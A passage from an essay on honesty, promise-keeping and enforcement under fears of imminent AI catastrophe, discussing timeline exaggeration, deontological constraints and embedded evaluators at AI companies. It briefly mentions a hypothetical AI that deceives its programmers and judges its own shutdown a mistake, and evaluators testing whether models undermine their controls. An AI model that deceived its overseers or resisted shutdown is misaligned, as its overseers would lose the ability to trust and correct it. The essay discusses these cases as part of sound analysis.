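Carla may also be wrong about the date. Suppose she exaggerates how soon AI will become dangerous. If the danger does arrive within three years, the exaggeration adds 1 percentage point to the chance of survival. If it arrives much later, anyone can see that the date has passed, even without a whistleblower, and the chance falls by 5 points because people remember the false alarm. The exaggeration therefore helps only if she is more than five-sixths (about 83%) sure of the early date.

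The research group Forethought recommends a similar calculation for deciding when to spend resources on making AI go better. Its *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) multiplies the probability of each forecast by the difference a person's actions would make if it came true. Its *Broad Timelines* argues that most people shouldn't commit to either early or late dates.

An honest person can lose credibility by the same route. Jack Clark (2025), in *What if the timelines are correct?*, described this as a dilemma of his own. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had until then backed only "no regret" measures that would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040, such as independent testing and better monitoring of the economy. He worried that these would fall far short if it arrived in 2026 or 2027. But the stronger measures were ones he might regret if it didn't:

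- Extreme security at AI companies would slow their work and make life miserable for staff, and the companies might later abandon it.
- Compulsory testing before release would add costs and could provoke a political backlash.
- Dramatic demonstrations of how people might misuse AI could win over officials. If the misuse then failed to happen, those who had given the warning would look like Chicken Little, and people would take less notice of the next one.

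Clark did not conclude that people should avoid these measures, and none of them involves lying. But they all reduce trust that their supporters may need later, and a person who is sure the catastrophe will come soon will give up too much of it.

In 2023, soon after prominent AI scientists and company heads began to warn publicly of extinction, someone raised the same worry on a forum popular with people who work on such risks. The author thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. By 2028, the warnings might look silly, and politicians who had staked their reputations on them would be embarrassed. Leaders could then have stopped listening just as the world entered the most dangerous period. The author advised campaigners to say plainly that nobody knew the date. Some readers doubted that AI would look harmless by 2028, because it would keep doing impressive things. Another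 answered that impressive and useful products were exactly what would make the warnings seem foolish.

The backlash came sooner than the author had feared. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). One target of such criticism was *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in which AI overtakes people in 2027 and may soon afterwards kill them. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that when one of the scenario's creators postponed the date, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled.

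Those verdicts came before 2027 began. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project again expected an AI able to match the staff of an AI company to arrive in 2027 (Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). The 2023 author may therefore have been wrong about the dates but right about the politics. Forecasters can lose trust when they revise a forecast honestly, even if their first version turns out to be nearly correct.

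This lost trust matters now because some heads of AI companies have proposed that developers coordinate to slow down, which would require the public and their rivals to believe them. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published on the website of the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) dismissed these leaders' warnings about AI as self-promotion and listed technology executives' earlier failed predictions, from the end of spam to people on Mars. Alexander (2026) replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that many of these leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and that independent experts were just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.

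Alexander has the better evidence about motives, but Jones shows that in practice many listeners do not distinguish between people who have made different predictions. When one technology executive exaggerates, others lose credibility, so each has too little reason to be careful.

### When exposure would come too late

The argument from survival is weakest for lies that will probably stay hidden until the danger has passed or the catastrophe has happened, because exposure after that can't affect whether humanity survives. The detection lag mattered to Ann because it affected whether she would live to be punished, but it matters to Carla because it affects whether the truth will come out while trust is still needed.

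Suppose the chance per year that someone exposes the lie is constant, and so is the chance per year that the crisis ends, well or badly. If, on average, exposure would take E years and the crisis will last T years, the chance that exposure comes first is T/(T + E). With Carla's estimates, the lie helps if E is more than five times T. The table shows how much the lie changes the chance of survival, in percentage points.

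| Average time until exposure | Crisis ends in 1 year on average | Crisis ends in 3 years on average | Crisis ends in 10 years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 year** | −2.0 | −3.5 | −4.5 |
| **5 years** | 0 | −1.3 | −3.0 |
| **15 years** | +0.6 | 0 | −1.4 |
| **30 years** | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

So how soon the catastrophe would come matters to someone who cares only about survival, but how likely it is doesn't. A lie that would take 15 years to come out does harm if the crisis is ten years away, but does good if it is one year away.

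Few important lies last that long. If one person knows the truth and has a 3% chance each year of revealing it, the lie lasts about 33 years on average. If ten people know and each is equally likely to talk, it lasts a little over three. The crisis is expected to last three years, so Carla's lie could help if she told nobody, but not if she needed a team. Another crisis may also follow right after the first, perhaps with a more capable AI, and a lie exposed between the two would still do its damage.

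Other people can make the same calculation. If officials know that campaigners have the most reason to lie in the final months, when nobody has time to check, they will discount what campaigners say then. Carla's lie may fail because nobody believes it. An honest colleague reporting a real emergency would face the same disbelief, and could overcome it only with evidence that officials could check at once or a record of telling the truth even when it was against their interests.

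## Reasons for honesty that do not depend on a future

Suppose Carla believes a lie would improve humanity's chance of survival, and nobody will expose it until the crisis is over. Then neither her reputation nor her concern for humanity gives her a reason not to tell it. She might still refuse because she follows a rule against lying. Philosophers call such a rule a deontological constraint if it holds even when breaking it seems to have better results.

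People who defend constraints such as honesty rarely appeal to punishment. Expecting imminent catastrophe still weakens some of their reasons, though less than it weakens selfish ones.

### Distrust of one's own calculation

In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky defended rules against doing certain things even when they seem right. One reason is that people run on "corrupted hardware", so someone who concludes that they should rob a bank for the greater good is more likely to have fooled themselves than to have found a real exception. Another is that some acts are "black-swan bets", which often turn out well but sometimes end in disaster for reasons the person never considered.

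People urged Yudkowsky to lie about the coming of superhuman AI to win more support. He complained that none of them mentioned how much protection a lie needs from other truths and from every method of finding out the truth. Someone who invents a statistic, for example, will later have to discourage anyone who wants to check it.

Even a small, well-meant lie can do damage the liar didn't foresee. *Commonsense Good, Creative Good* describes a vegan who eats a bad meal at a vegan restaurant and wonders whether to leave a good review for the animals' sake. Other diners might trust the review, try the food and decide that even the best vegan cooking is terrible. Better vegan restaurants might also find it harder to stand out.

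Carla's confidence in her own judgement can mislead her even if she is usually right. Suppose she considers lying on 1,000 occasions, and lying would help on ten of them. If she judges 90% of cases correctly, she will approve nine of the ten helpful lies and 99 of the 990 harmful ones. When she concludes that she should lie, she is right only 9 times out of 108, or about 8% of the time. For half of the lies she approves to be helpful, she would have to approve fewer than 1% of the harmful ones. The result depends heavily on helpful lies being rare. If half of the lies she considered were helpful, 90% of those she approved would be helpful too.

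Yudkowsky argued that if she allows for her own errors and calculates again, the second calculation can go wrong in the same way as the first. He compared this to an AI, still under construction, that decides to deceive its programmers. They would want it to shut down automatically, without reconsidering, because an AI with faulty goals would probably judge the shutdown to be a mistake. He also thought it silly to wait for a strong temptation before asking whether one is wiser than one's rules, and observed that people who try to improve on their ethics always seem to make them more lenient.

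This is a good answer to someone who makes exceptions in the heat of the moment, but it is less convincing against exceptions that people worked out calmly in advance and had others check. Yudkowsky would not say that injunctions should hold in every conceivable situation.

The problem gets worse when many people make such calculations and reach different answers. Karnofsky (2022), in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, worried about this in effective altruism, a movement he helped fund that tries to do as much good as possible. Many of its members lean towards utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, and he thought it unclear whether a utilitarian should keep a promise that gets in the way of doing something better. Even if 80% of members decided in favour of honesty and 20% against, he expected the community to become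 unusually dishonest, which might give the 80% less reason to be honest. With those proportions, a random team of five would have only a 33% chance of having no member willing to deceive the others.

A utilitarian could reply that the 20% have miscalculated, since a movement full of distrust will do less good. Karnofsky agreed that it probably would do less good, but pointed out that spreading a goal can still set that goal back, because people will act on their own interpretations of it. He also thought honesty was good in itself, and said he would be uncomfortable with an argument against it even if the reasoning seemed sound.

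In *The train to crazy town*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) proposes a way to take moral arguments seriously without letting them justify fraud or violence. Chappell argues that people should reject "naive instrumentalism", which means breaking a norm whenever a calculation suggests it would help. To decide whether a case is a real exception, they can ask whether common sense would recognise it as one, as with lying to a murderer about where a victim is hiding. Chappell's reasons for this test are that common sense may contain information about which acts backfire, and that it affects how other people will react.

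Chappell acknowledges that common sense has also supported slavery, so he uses common sense to rule out drastic means but not to decide which causes deserve help. On this view, Carla can devote her life to a danger that most people consider far-fetched, but she can't lie to them about it.

An imminent catastrophe weakens part of this case. Other people's reactions matter less if they have little time to react, and a black-swan bet may not have time to go wrong. Common sense about which lies backfire also comes from a world where people usually had years to find out. But Carla can still be wrong about the present. Officials may not believe her statistic, or may respond to it with a bad policy. Her forecast could also be wrong, and she should be especially suspicious of it if she is using it to excuse a lie.

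### What if everyone did the same?

Constraints can also make sense for someone whose calculation is correct. Almost every political leader has some armed opponent who is convinced that killing the leader would save lives, and if all these opponents acted on their beliefs, no leader would be safe. Alexander argues in *What Deontological Bars?* that even a brilliant forecaster who knows that one assassination would turn out well should hold back, because far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than really are.

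Alexander wrote the essay in response to a dispute among people who worry about AI. Some support the least irresponsible developers, while others campaign to stop AI development, and each group suspects the other may be breaking a constraint. To find out what the constraints are, he tested several general rules on two cases: whether Ukraine should abolish its army, given that the world would be better if every country did, and whether he may use his blog to exaggerate the benefits of an excellent charity.

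| Proposed rule | Ukraine's army | Exaggerating on a blog |
|---|---|---|
| **Act as if everyone would follow your example** | Abolish it | Forbidden |
| **Don't be the first to break a norm that generally works** | Keep it | Allowed, since many people already exaggerate online |
| **Don't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless your enemies are already breaking the norm against you** | Keep it | Forbidden |

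Only the last rule gives the answers Alexander thinks are right. If Ukraine disarmed, its enemies would keep their armies and could defeat it. Other bloggers who exaggerate are not acting against him in particular, and he can keep blogging without exaggerating too.

He has doubts about this rule too. He doesn't think losing 10% of his subscribers to rivals who spread misinformation would justify spreading it himself, but he can't say how large a loss would, or whether any would. He also fears some people will seize on any sign that a norm has collapsed. There have been several attempts to assassinate President Trump, and he thinks even a successful one wouldn't justify retaliation, but he expects somebody would disagree. The rule also seems to allow someone to work as a concentration camp guard if they would be slightly less brutal than the others.

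Because of the exception for norms that others have already broken, part of the last-period argument still applies. Suppose a campaign's opponents lie, and the campaign needs to win only one of a series of yearly votes. It has a 45% chance of winning each vote if it stays honest and a 55% chance if it lies too. With ten votes to come, its chance of winning at least one is 99.7% if it is honest and 99.97% if it lies. If the catastrophe leaves time for only one vote, honesty lowers its chance by ten percentage points. A person who expects the end soon can therefore argue more easily that keeping the norm means certain defeat.

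An approaching end does not by itself break a norm, so the exception for norms that have already failed does not excuse someone who cheats merely because nobody will be around to punish them. The exception is more dangerous when people suspect one another. Ann may treat her suspicion that Ben will cheat first as proof that the norm has failed, and so cheat herself. She would be less likely to start the collapse she fears if she counted only breaches that had happened.

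Alexander's example of an army also differs from lying in who is harmed. Ukraine's soldiers fight the country that attacked it, but a campaigner who answers a company's lies with her own deceives voters, who have broken no norm.

People who disagree about the facts may also disagree about whether someone has broken a constraint. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a response to Alexander, argues that the actor's beliefs should decide this. Suppose there is a constraint against supporting companies likely to cause extreme harm. Someone who sincerely expects a company to be safe does not break the constraint by working there, even if the company turns out to be dangerous. Critics should say that this person is mistaken about the company rather than accuse them of violating a constraint. By the same reasoning, someone who sincerely forecasts a catastrophe that doesn't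 happen has made an error but has not lied.

One commenter objected that a rule should coordinate people with different beliefs, including people who think it gives the wrong answer in the case at hand. Another thought that "thou shalt not kill" helps coordinate a community because it is short and clear, and that a list of conditions would take away that strength. The essay's author replied that people already understand it as a ban on murder, which has to be intentional.

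These positions are easier to reconcile for lying than for killing. Whether Carla is lying depends on whether she believes her own statistic, so a rule against lying has to refer to that belief, but not to her belief about when the world will end. If the rule exempted everyone who was sure enough that a lie would help, it would no longer restrain the people most tempted to lie.

### Why it can pay to be trustworthy even once

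In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that even self-interested people should accept moral constraints. He called his solution to the problem illustrated by the prisoner's dilemma "constrained maximisation". As Darwall summarises it, people should be willing to keep mutually beneficial agreements even when they would gain by breaking them, because others will often make such agreements only with people who will keep them.

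Parfit (1984) described a case in which this matters even though the two people deal with each other only once. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver is a stranger, who would take him home for a reward, but he can't pay until they arrive. He also can't lie convincingly. In Parfit's version he risks a night in the desert. *Parfit’s Hitchhiker* discusses a version in which he will die there, so suppose that he values his life at $1 million and that the reward is $1,000. If he never does anything that he believes will be worse for him, the case unfolds as follows:

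1. Once he is home, he will have nothing to gain by paying, since the driver has already rescued him.
2. He will therefore keep the $1,000.
3. He knows this while he is still in the desert, so he cannot sincerely promise to pay.
4. The driver sees that he is lying and leaves him there.

A man who keeps promises even at his own expense can sincerely promise to pay. The driver believes him and takes him home, so he loses $1,000 but survives. The selfish man can't get the same result by deciding in the desert to pay, because he knows he won't go through with it, and nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do.

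If a driver gives a man a ride because she trusts his promise to pay her afterwards, he benefits from being trustworthy before he has to keep the promise, so he doesn't need a second meeting to make trustworthiness worthwhile. A catastrophe next year would not change this, provided that the driver would still have time to enjoy the money.

The argument requires the driver to tell the two men apart, though not perfectly. Let a be the chance that the driver believes a trustworthy man and b the chance that the driver believes a selfish one. The trustworthy man can expect a × $999,000 and the selfish man b × $1,000,000. The trustworthy man therefore does better if b is less than 99.9% of a, which requires only a slightly perceptive driver. If the rescue were worth just $1,500, b would have to be less than a third of a. A driver who believed 90% of trustworthy people would then have to disbelieve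 more than 70% of selfish ones. If the driver couldn't tell them apart at all, the trustworthy man would be no more likely to get a lift than the selfish one, and would lose $1,000 whenever he got one.

When both sides have to keep a promise, each must judge the other. Suppose two promise-keepers recognise each other with probability r and then cooperate, while a cheat passes for a promise-keeper with probability f. If a share q of the population keeps promises, it pays to be one of them when

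r/f > 1 + g + ℓ(1 − q)/q,

where g is again the extra gain from cheating and ℓ the loss from being the only one to keep faith. If both are 1 and half of the population keeps promises, promise-keepers must recognise one another more than three times as often as they mistake a cheat for one of their own. If only 10% keep promises, the figure rises to 11 times. When fear of a catastrophe makes some people dishonest, the rest therefore need to be better judges of character if honesty is still to pay.

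Computer programs could in principle judge each other far more accurately than people can. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* describes work by MIRI on programs that play a single prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code is in different languages. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people's position to a used-car buyer's. For a buyer who values a working car at $10,000 and a broken one at nothing, paying $8,000 makes sense only if the car has at least an 80% chance of working. A buyer who can't tell which sellers are honest may refuse to buy from any of them, so honest sellers lose sales too.

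### Is it rational to pay once you are home?

Parfit agreed that it can be rational to become trustworthy, but he denied that this makes it rational to keep a promise that no longer benefits you. His example was a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats stop working on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does while insane is still irrational. In the same way, a self-interested hitchhiker would have good reason to make himself trustworthy but no reason to pay the driver once he got home. Roh (2005) likewise concludes in *Is the Disposition of Constrained Maximization Chosen Rationally?* that Gauthier's arguments fail as long as he defines rationality as maximising one's own interests.

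Promises could work almost as well in practice even if Gauthier is wrong that keeping them is rational. If the hitchhiker is the kind of person who pays, the driver will rescue him either way. Parfit also described a writer, Kate, who enjoys her work because she cares so much about the quality of her books. She sometimes works until she collapses, but if she cared less, her work would bore her and she would be worse off overall. A trustworthy person can similarly accept that keeping a promise will occasionally hurt them, because being less trustworthy would leave them worse off overall.

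The objection matters more for people who could change. If the hitchhiker could turn selfish once he got home, doing so would be in his interest, and a driver who foresaw this would leave him in the desert. Trustworthiness is therefore useful only if it is hard to give up. Someone who isn't already trustworthy may not be able to become so just by seeing that it would benefit them.

Evolution may have made trustworthiness hard to give up. According to what Yudkowsky and Soares call the standard explanation, our ancestors benefited from keeping promises because they dealt with the same people repeatedly. But those benefits often came much later, and a general dislike of lying and cheating evolved more easily than a tendency to keep promises only when reputation was at stake. This would explain why people sometimes keep a promise when they have nothing more to gain, as some players do in the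 last round of an experiment, and why a few have chosen death over dishonour.

If this account is right, honour doesn't disappear when someone learns that the future will be short, because the feeling never depended on a calculation about the future. But people may not feel it towards everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares note that promises appear in nearly every known culture, but keeping deals with strangers and foreigners does not. A dislike of cheating that evolved in everyday dealings may also be too weak to stop someone from lying when they believe the lie would save their children.

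Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, think people should not make deals they don't plan to keep, whoever or whatever the other party is. They apply this rule even where a broken promise would have no obvious victim. In 2024, some users found that ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers if they promised it $2,000, which they had no intention of paying. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this wrong, although they think ChatGPT probably isn't conscious.

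### When extinction is at stake

Most people who accept constraints also accept that the constraints can give way when the stakes are high enough. They might condemn a lie that saves someone money but approve of one that saves a city. If the danger is human extinction, a constraint with this exception may rule out very few lies. Suppose Carla would lie only if it saved at least a million lives in expectation. With eight billion people alive, a lie that raised the chance of survival by one in 8,000 would be enough. If she also counted a trillion people who might live in the future, an increase of one in a million would be enough.

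*Getting on a different train* compares this kind of reasoning to an express train, because a person who gives the numbers any weight may be unable to stop before reaching its most extreme conclusions. Rejecting utilitarianism does not solve the problem. Chappell points out that moderate deontologists, who accept constraints only up to some threshold, would also have to choose the option with the best results in such an extreme case.

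Chappell's solution is to question whether breaking the rule would help. High stakes make a mistake worse without making a lie more likely to succeed. In the earlier example, Carla was right about only 8% of the lies she approved. Suppose each helpful lie raises the chance of survival by 1 percentage point and each harmful one lowers it by the same amount. Each lie she approves then lowers the chance of survival by about 0.8 points on average, and the expected loss of life grows with the number of lives at stake. *Deontic Fictionalism*, also by Chappell, adds that a rule can be worth following and teaching even if anyone can imagine exceptions to it.

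This is a strong reply to people who have no special evidence that their case is different, but a weaker one to people who do. In the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three others boarded a Norwegian ferry to sink a shipment of heavy water, which Germany wanted for its nuclear programme. When a watchman found them, Haukelid said they were escaping the Gestapo, and the watchman let them stay. Haukelid considered warning him but decided it might endanger the mission. The ferry sank and 18 people died.

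Yudkowsky tells this story in *Ethical Injunctions* and writes that he cannot say a word against what Haukelid did, though he thinks Germany very likely would not have built a bomb anyway. Haukelid's choice is hard to condemn given what he could have known, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a constraint should never be broken. But even in this unusually good case for an exception, the deception may have achieved much less than the people who carried it out hoped.

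There is a further reason to keep promises that does not apply to lying to strangers. In *Prices or Bindings?*, an essay from October 2008, Yudkowsky considered a serial killer who tells a priest that he plans to kill again. He argued that the priest should not turn the killer in, because without the secrecy of confession the killer would never have come. In a later discussion of the essay, readers debated whether anyone should keep their word even if the world would be lost as a result. One explained that Yudkowsky saw never breaking his word as choosing to have the opportunity to save the world. Like the hitchhiker, he could get other people's help only if they believed that he would keep his promise afterwards.

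This argument applies especially to agreements about AI. Suppose the heads of two companies promise each other to stop dangerous research, but each would break a promise to prevent extinction. Either might later become convinced that the other is cheating, or that only their own company can build the technology safely, and secretly start again. If each independently has a 30% chance of reaching such a conclusion, the chance that both keep the agreement is only 49%. Extinction is always at stake in agreements of this kind, so an exception for preventing it is broader than it sounds.

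People who make no such exception will sometimes have to keep a promise that turns out to be disastrous. One reader accepted this, because adding "unless my future self decides the promise is stupid" to every promise would make promises much weaker. The argument also gives Carla little reason not to lie to officials who would believe her whatever kind of person she was. To be deterred, she would also have to doubt her own judgement or believe that lying is wrong in itself.

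Even in negotiations, people benefit from keeping their word whatever the consequences only if others can tell that they will. In ordinary life, someone who would never break a promise behaves exactly like someone who would break one only to prevent extinction, so a partner can't tell from past behavior which of the two they are dealing with.

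## Bonds, inspection and law when reputation is weak

If Ann can't tell whether Ben would keep his word, she can try to arrange their dealings so that he wouldn't gain by breaking it. Economists devised most of the standard remedies for ordinary last periods, such as an employee's final year before retirement. Some rely on a reward or punishment that comes decades later, so they lose most of their force when everyone's future may end at once. Others work within weeks or months, so even a very gloomy forecast barely weakens them.

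### Deposits and pensions

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Gary Becker and George Stigler asked how to stop police officers from taking bribes. The threat of dismissal works poorly on an officer who is about to retire. They proposed that recruits pay an entrance fee, receive the income from it as extra salary while they serve, and get its value back as a pension when they leave. Corrupt officers would forfeit the money if caught, so they would have a lot to lose even on their last day.

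The size of the deposit needed to deter someone from breaking a promise depends on how much they could gain and how likely they are to be found out. Suppose Ben could gain $1 million by breaking a promise, with a 50% chance of being found out before his deposit is due back. In ordinary times, a $2 million deposit is just enough to deter him. If he fears a catastrophe, he also considers that he may not live to get the deposit back even if he is honest. With a 50% chance of catastrophe within three years, and ignoring interest, the deposit must be $2.1 million if it is due back in three months, $4 million if due in three years, and $20 million if due in ten.

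Losing a deposit won't bother Ben much if he expects a catastrophe before he gets it back, so the deposit should be due back soon. But a deposit returned after three months deters only breaches discovered within those three months, so a short deposit period requires quick inspection.

Deferred pay works like a bond that workers get back late in their careers. Edward Lazear argued in *Why Is There Mandatory Retirement?* (1979) that firms may pay workers less than they produce when they are young and more when they are old. Workers who shirk risk losing the well-paid years, so they have a reason to work hard throughout their careers. The arrangement also makes old workers want to stay too long, which is how Lazear explained mandatory retirement. If the risk of catastrophe stays constant, a dollar of deferred pay due in 30 years is worth 35 cents to someone with the 10% forecast but only a tenth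 of a cent to someone with the 50% forecast.

Whoever holds a deposit must also be trustworthy, unlike the administrators of the drug market Evolution. A holder who expects the same catastrophe as Ben has the same reason to steal the deposit as Ben has to cheat. Ann and Ben could make theft harder by requiring several people with different forecasts to approve any withdrawal.

### Colleagues with a longer future

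Organisations often outlive their members. In *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986), Jacques Crémer showed how this can sustain cooperation among people who will all leave eventually. In a firm with ten partners, where each stays for ten years and one leaves every year, the partner in the final year has no selfish reason to work hard, but the other nine do, because if they slack now, later partners may refuse to work hard for them.

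Hiring newcomers helps sustain trust only if they have much more of a future than people about to retire. Ordinarily, a recruit with 40 working years left has ten times as long as a colleague with four. Under a forecast of a 50% chance of catastrophe within three years, with a constant hazard rate, the recruit can expect only 4.3 more working years and the colleague 2.6. Neither can count on a later generation to repay their efforts. Hiring people who doubt the forecast would help more than hiring young people who believe it.

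Jean Tirole studied the reputation of whole groups in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). Outsiders often know little about a person's record, so they judge that person partly by how colleagues have behaved. This gives members a reason to keep one another honest. But in Tirole's model, a group can remain distrusted long after its dishonest members have left, because newcomers whom nobody trusts gain little by being honest.

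If the members of a group all expect the end soon, their shared reputation is worth as little to them as their individual ones. One exposed lie may still discredit an organisation within days, and if regaining trust takes ten years, people with the 50% forecast would see only a 10% chance of living until it is restored.

### Exchanging things at the same moment

Ann and Ben don't need to trust each other if they can hand over goods and money at the same moment. If they can't, they can divide a large exchange into small steps. In a $1 million deal with 100 equal steps, each person risks only $10,000 at a time. Neither method depends on a long future, so both protect Ann and Ben as well the week before a catastrophe as in ordinary times.

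Splitting a deal into small steps doesn't fully avoid backward induction. If Ben pays after each delivery, he has no selfish reason to pay for the last one, so in theory Ann won't make it, and the same reasoning then rules out every earlier delivery. Ann can reduce the problem by making the final steps very small, so that a modest deposit covers what Ben could gain by cheating.

Many promises about AI can't be exchanged in this way because they are promises not to do something for months or years. Two companies could switch off equal numbers of computer chips, one batch at a time, while each watched the other. But each would still need to know a month later that the other hadn't switched its chips back on.

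### What quicker inspection achieves

Suppose a company promises to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research. The earlier condition for honesty when discovery takes L years, exp(−hL) ≥ g/(1 + g), gives the largest temptation that this promise can withstand, as a multiple of what other people's cooperation is worth to the company:

g = 1/(exp(hL) − 1).

With the 50% forecast, h is 0.231 a year.

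1. If discovery takes three years, hL is 0.693 and exp(hL) is 2. The largest temptation is 1.
2. If discovery takes three months, hL is 0.058 and exp(hL) is 1.0595. The largest temptation is 16.8.

| Time until discovery | Largest temptation, 50% forecast | Largest temptation, 10% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **3 years** | 1 | 9 |
| **1 year** | 3.8 | 28 |
| **3 months** | 16.8 | 113 |

A company with the gloomier forecast can resist a larger temptation than one with the milder forecast if the first expects discovery within three months and the second expects it in three years.

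Inspectors can miss a breach. If they visit every three months but have only a 25% chance of noticing it each time, the largest temptation in the first company's case falls from 16.8 to 4.2. Suspicion of a rival also lowers the figure. It falls from 16.8 to 8.4 if the company thinks its rival is equally likely to keep a similar promise or to have been cheating from the start, and would lose as much by being cheated as it could gain by cheating. Inspecting both companies would reduce that suspicion.

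### How the remedies compare

A legal penalty works like a deposit, except that the cheat pays it afterwards. It ties up no money in advance, but it deters only if a court or regulator can collect it before the expected catastrophe. An order to stop selling a product can take effect much sooner than a fine that the company disputes for years.

| Remedy | Why it deters cheating | Force under a common end |
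|---|---|---|
| **Deposit** | The cheat forfeits money | Strong if discovery and repayment take months, weak if they take many years |
| **Deferred pay** | The cheat loses later wages or a pension | Weak, because few expect to collect |
| **Overlapping members** | Later members refuse to cooperate with the cheat | Weak, because newcomers lose their future too |
| **Group reputation** | Colleagues share the disgrace and so watch one another | Weak, because the group's name loses its future value |
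| **Small simultaneous steps** | There is little to gain at any one moment | Strong, because they don't rely on the future |
| **Inspection** | Others find out sooner and stop cooperating | Strong if it takes months, weak if it takes years |
| **Legal penalty** | The cheat pays a fine or has to stop | Strong if it is swift and large enough |

### Inspectors inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of an AI model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch some of the worst dangers, which may arise while a company is using the model internally. Two leading developers have let evaluators work inside their offices.

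In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced "employee-like access" for a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, but it can require the team to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

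METR had already been working there, assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff began on 12 August, finished on 29 October and published a week later. The process took 12 weeks, about as long as the quicker inspection in the example.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. Such an arrangement can reveal a breach quickly, as long as outsiders are willing to act on METR's word.

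On the same day, METR published a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that the company had set. This verdict became public 16 weeks after 15 July. With the 50% forecast, a promise could still withstand a temptation of about 13 if its breach came to light after 16 weeks.

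However, METR had found a disagreement about a difficult judgement, not a broken promise. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could clearly verify or disprove. An inspector can check whether a company spends a fifth of its computing power on safety, but could watch for years without being able to prove that it broke a promise to be careful.

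OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on 16 November with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's team of six has four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how redactions have affected its conclusions.

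Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, was due to start a six-week assessment pilot with OpenAI in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI will see the report before publication and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI broke a promise about such a model, the public might not learn of it from Transluce.

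OpenAI may also gain time before bad news comes out. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible when a report would show criminals how to exploit a flaw, but when the report concerns a broken promise, the delay adds to the detection lag. With the 50% forecast, if a three-month delay followed a three-month inspection, the largest temptation the company would resist would fall from 16.8 to 8.2.

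The limited access may be a bigger problem than the delay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken in September of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

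By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion about the models or the safeguards. If Meinke is right, quick publication will help little, because a company that knows where the inspectors can't look can cheat there with little risk of being caught.

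Inspectors may also go easy on a company so that it will invite them back. Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access during the pilot. Transluce isn't taking payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused, which should help. The last-period effect may also help, because an inspector who expects few further inspections has less reason to trade a gentle report for later access.

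Better inspection may take years to build. In September, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what inspectors should see and no settled way to pay them. Someone with the 50% forecast would see about a 31% chance of reaching the end of those five years.

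### Whether penalties could arrive in time

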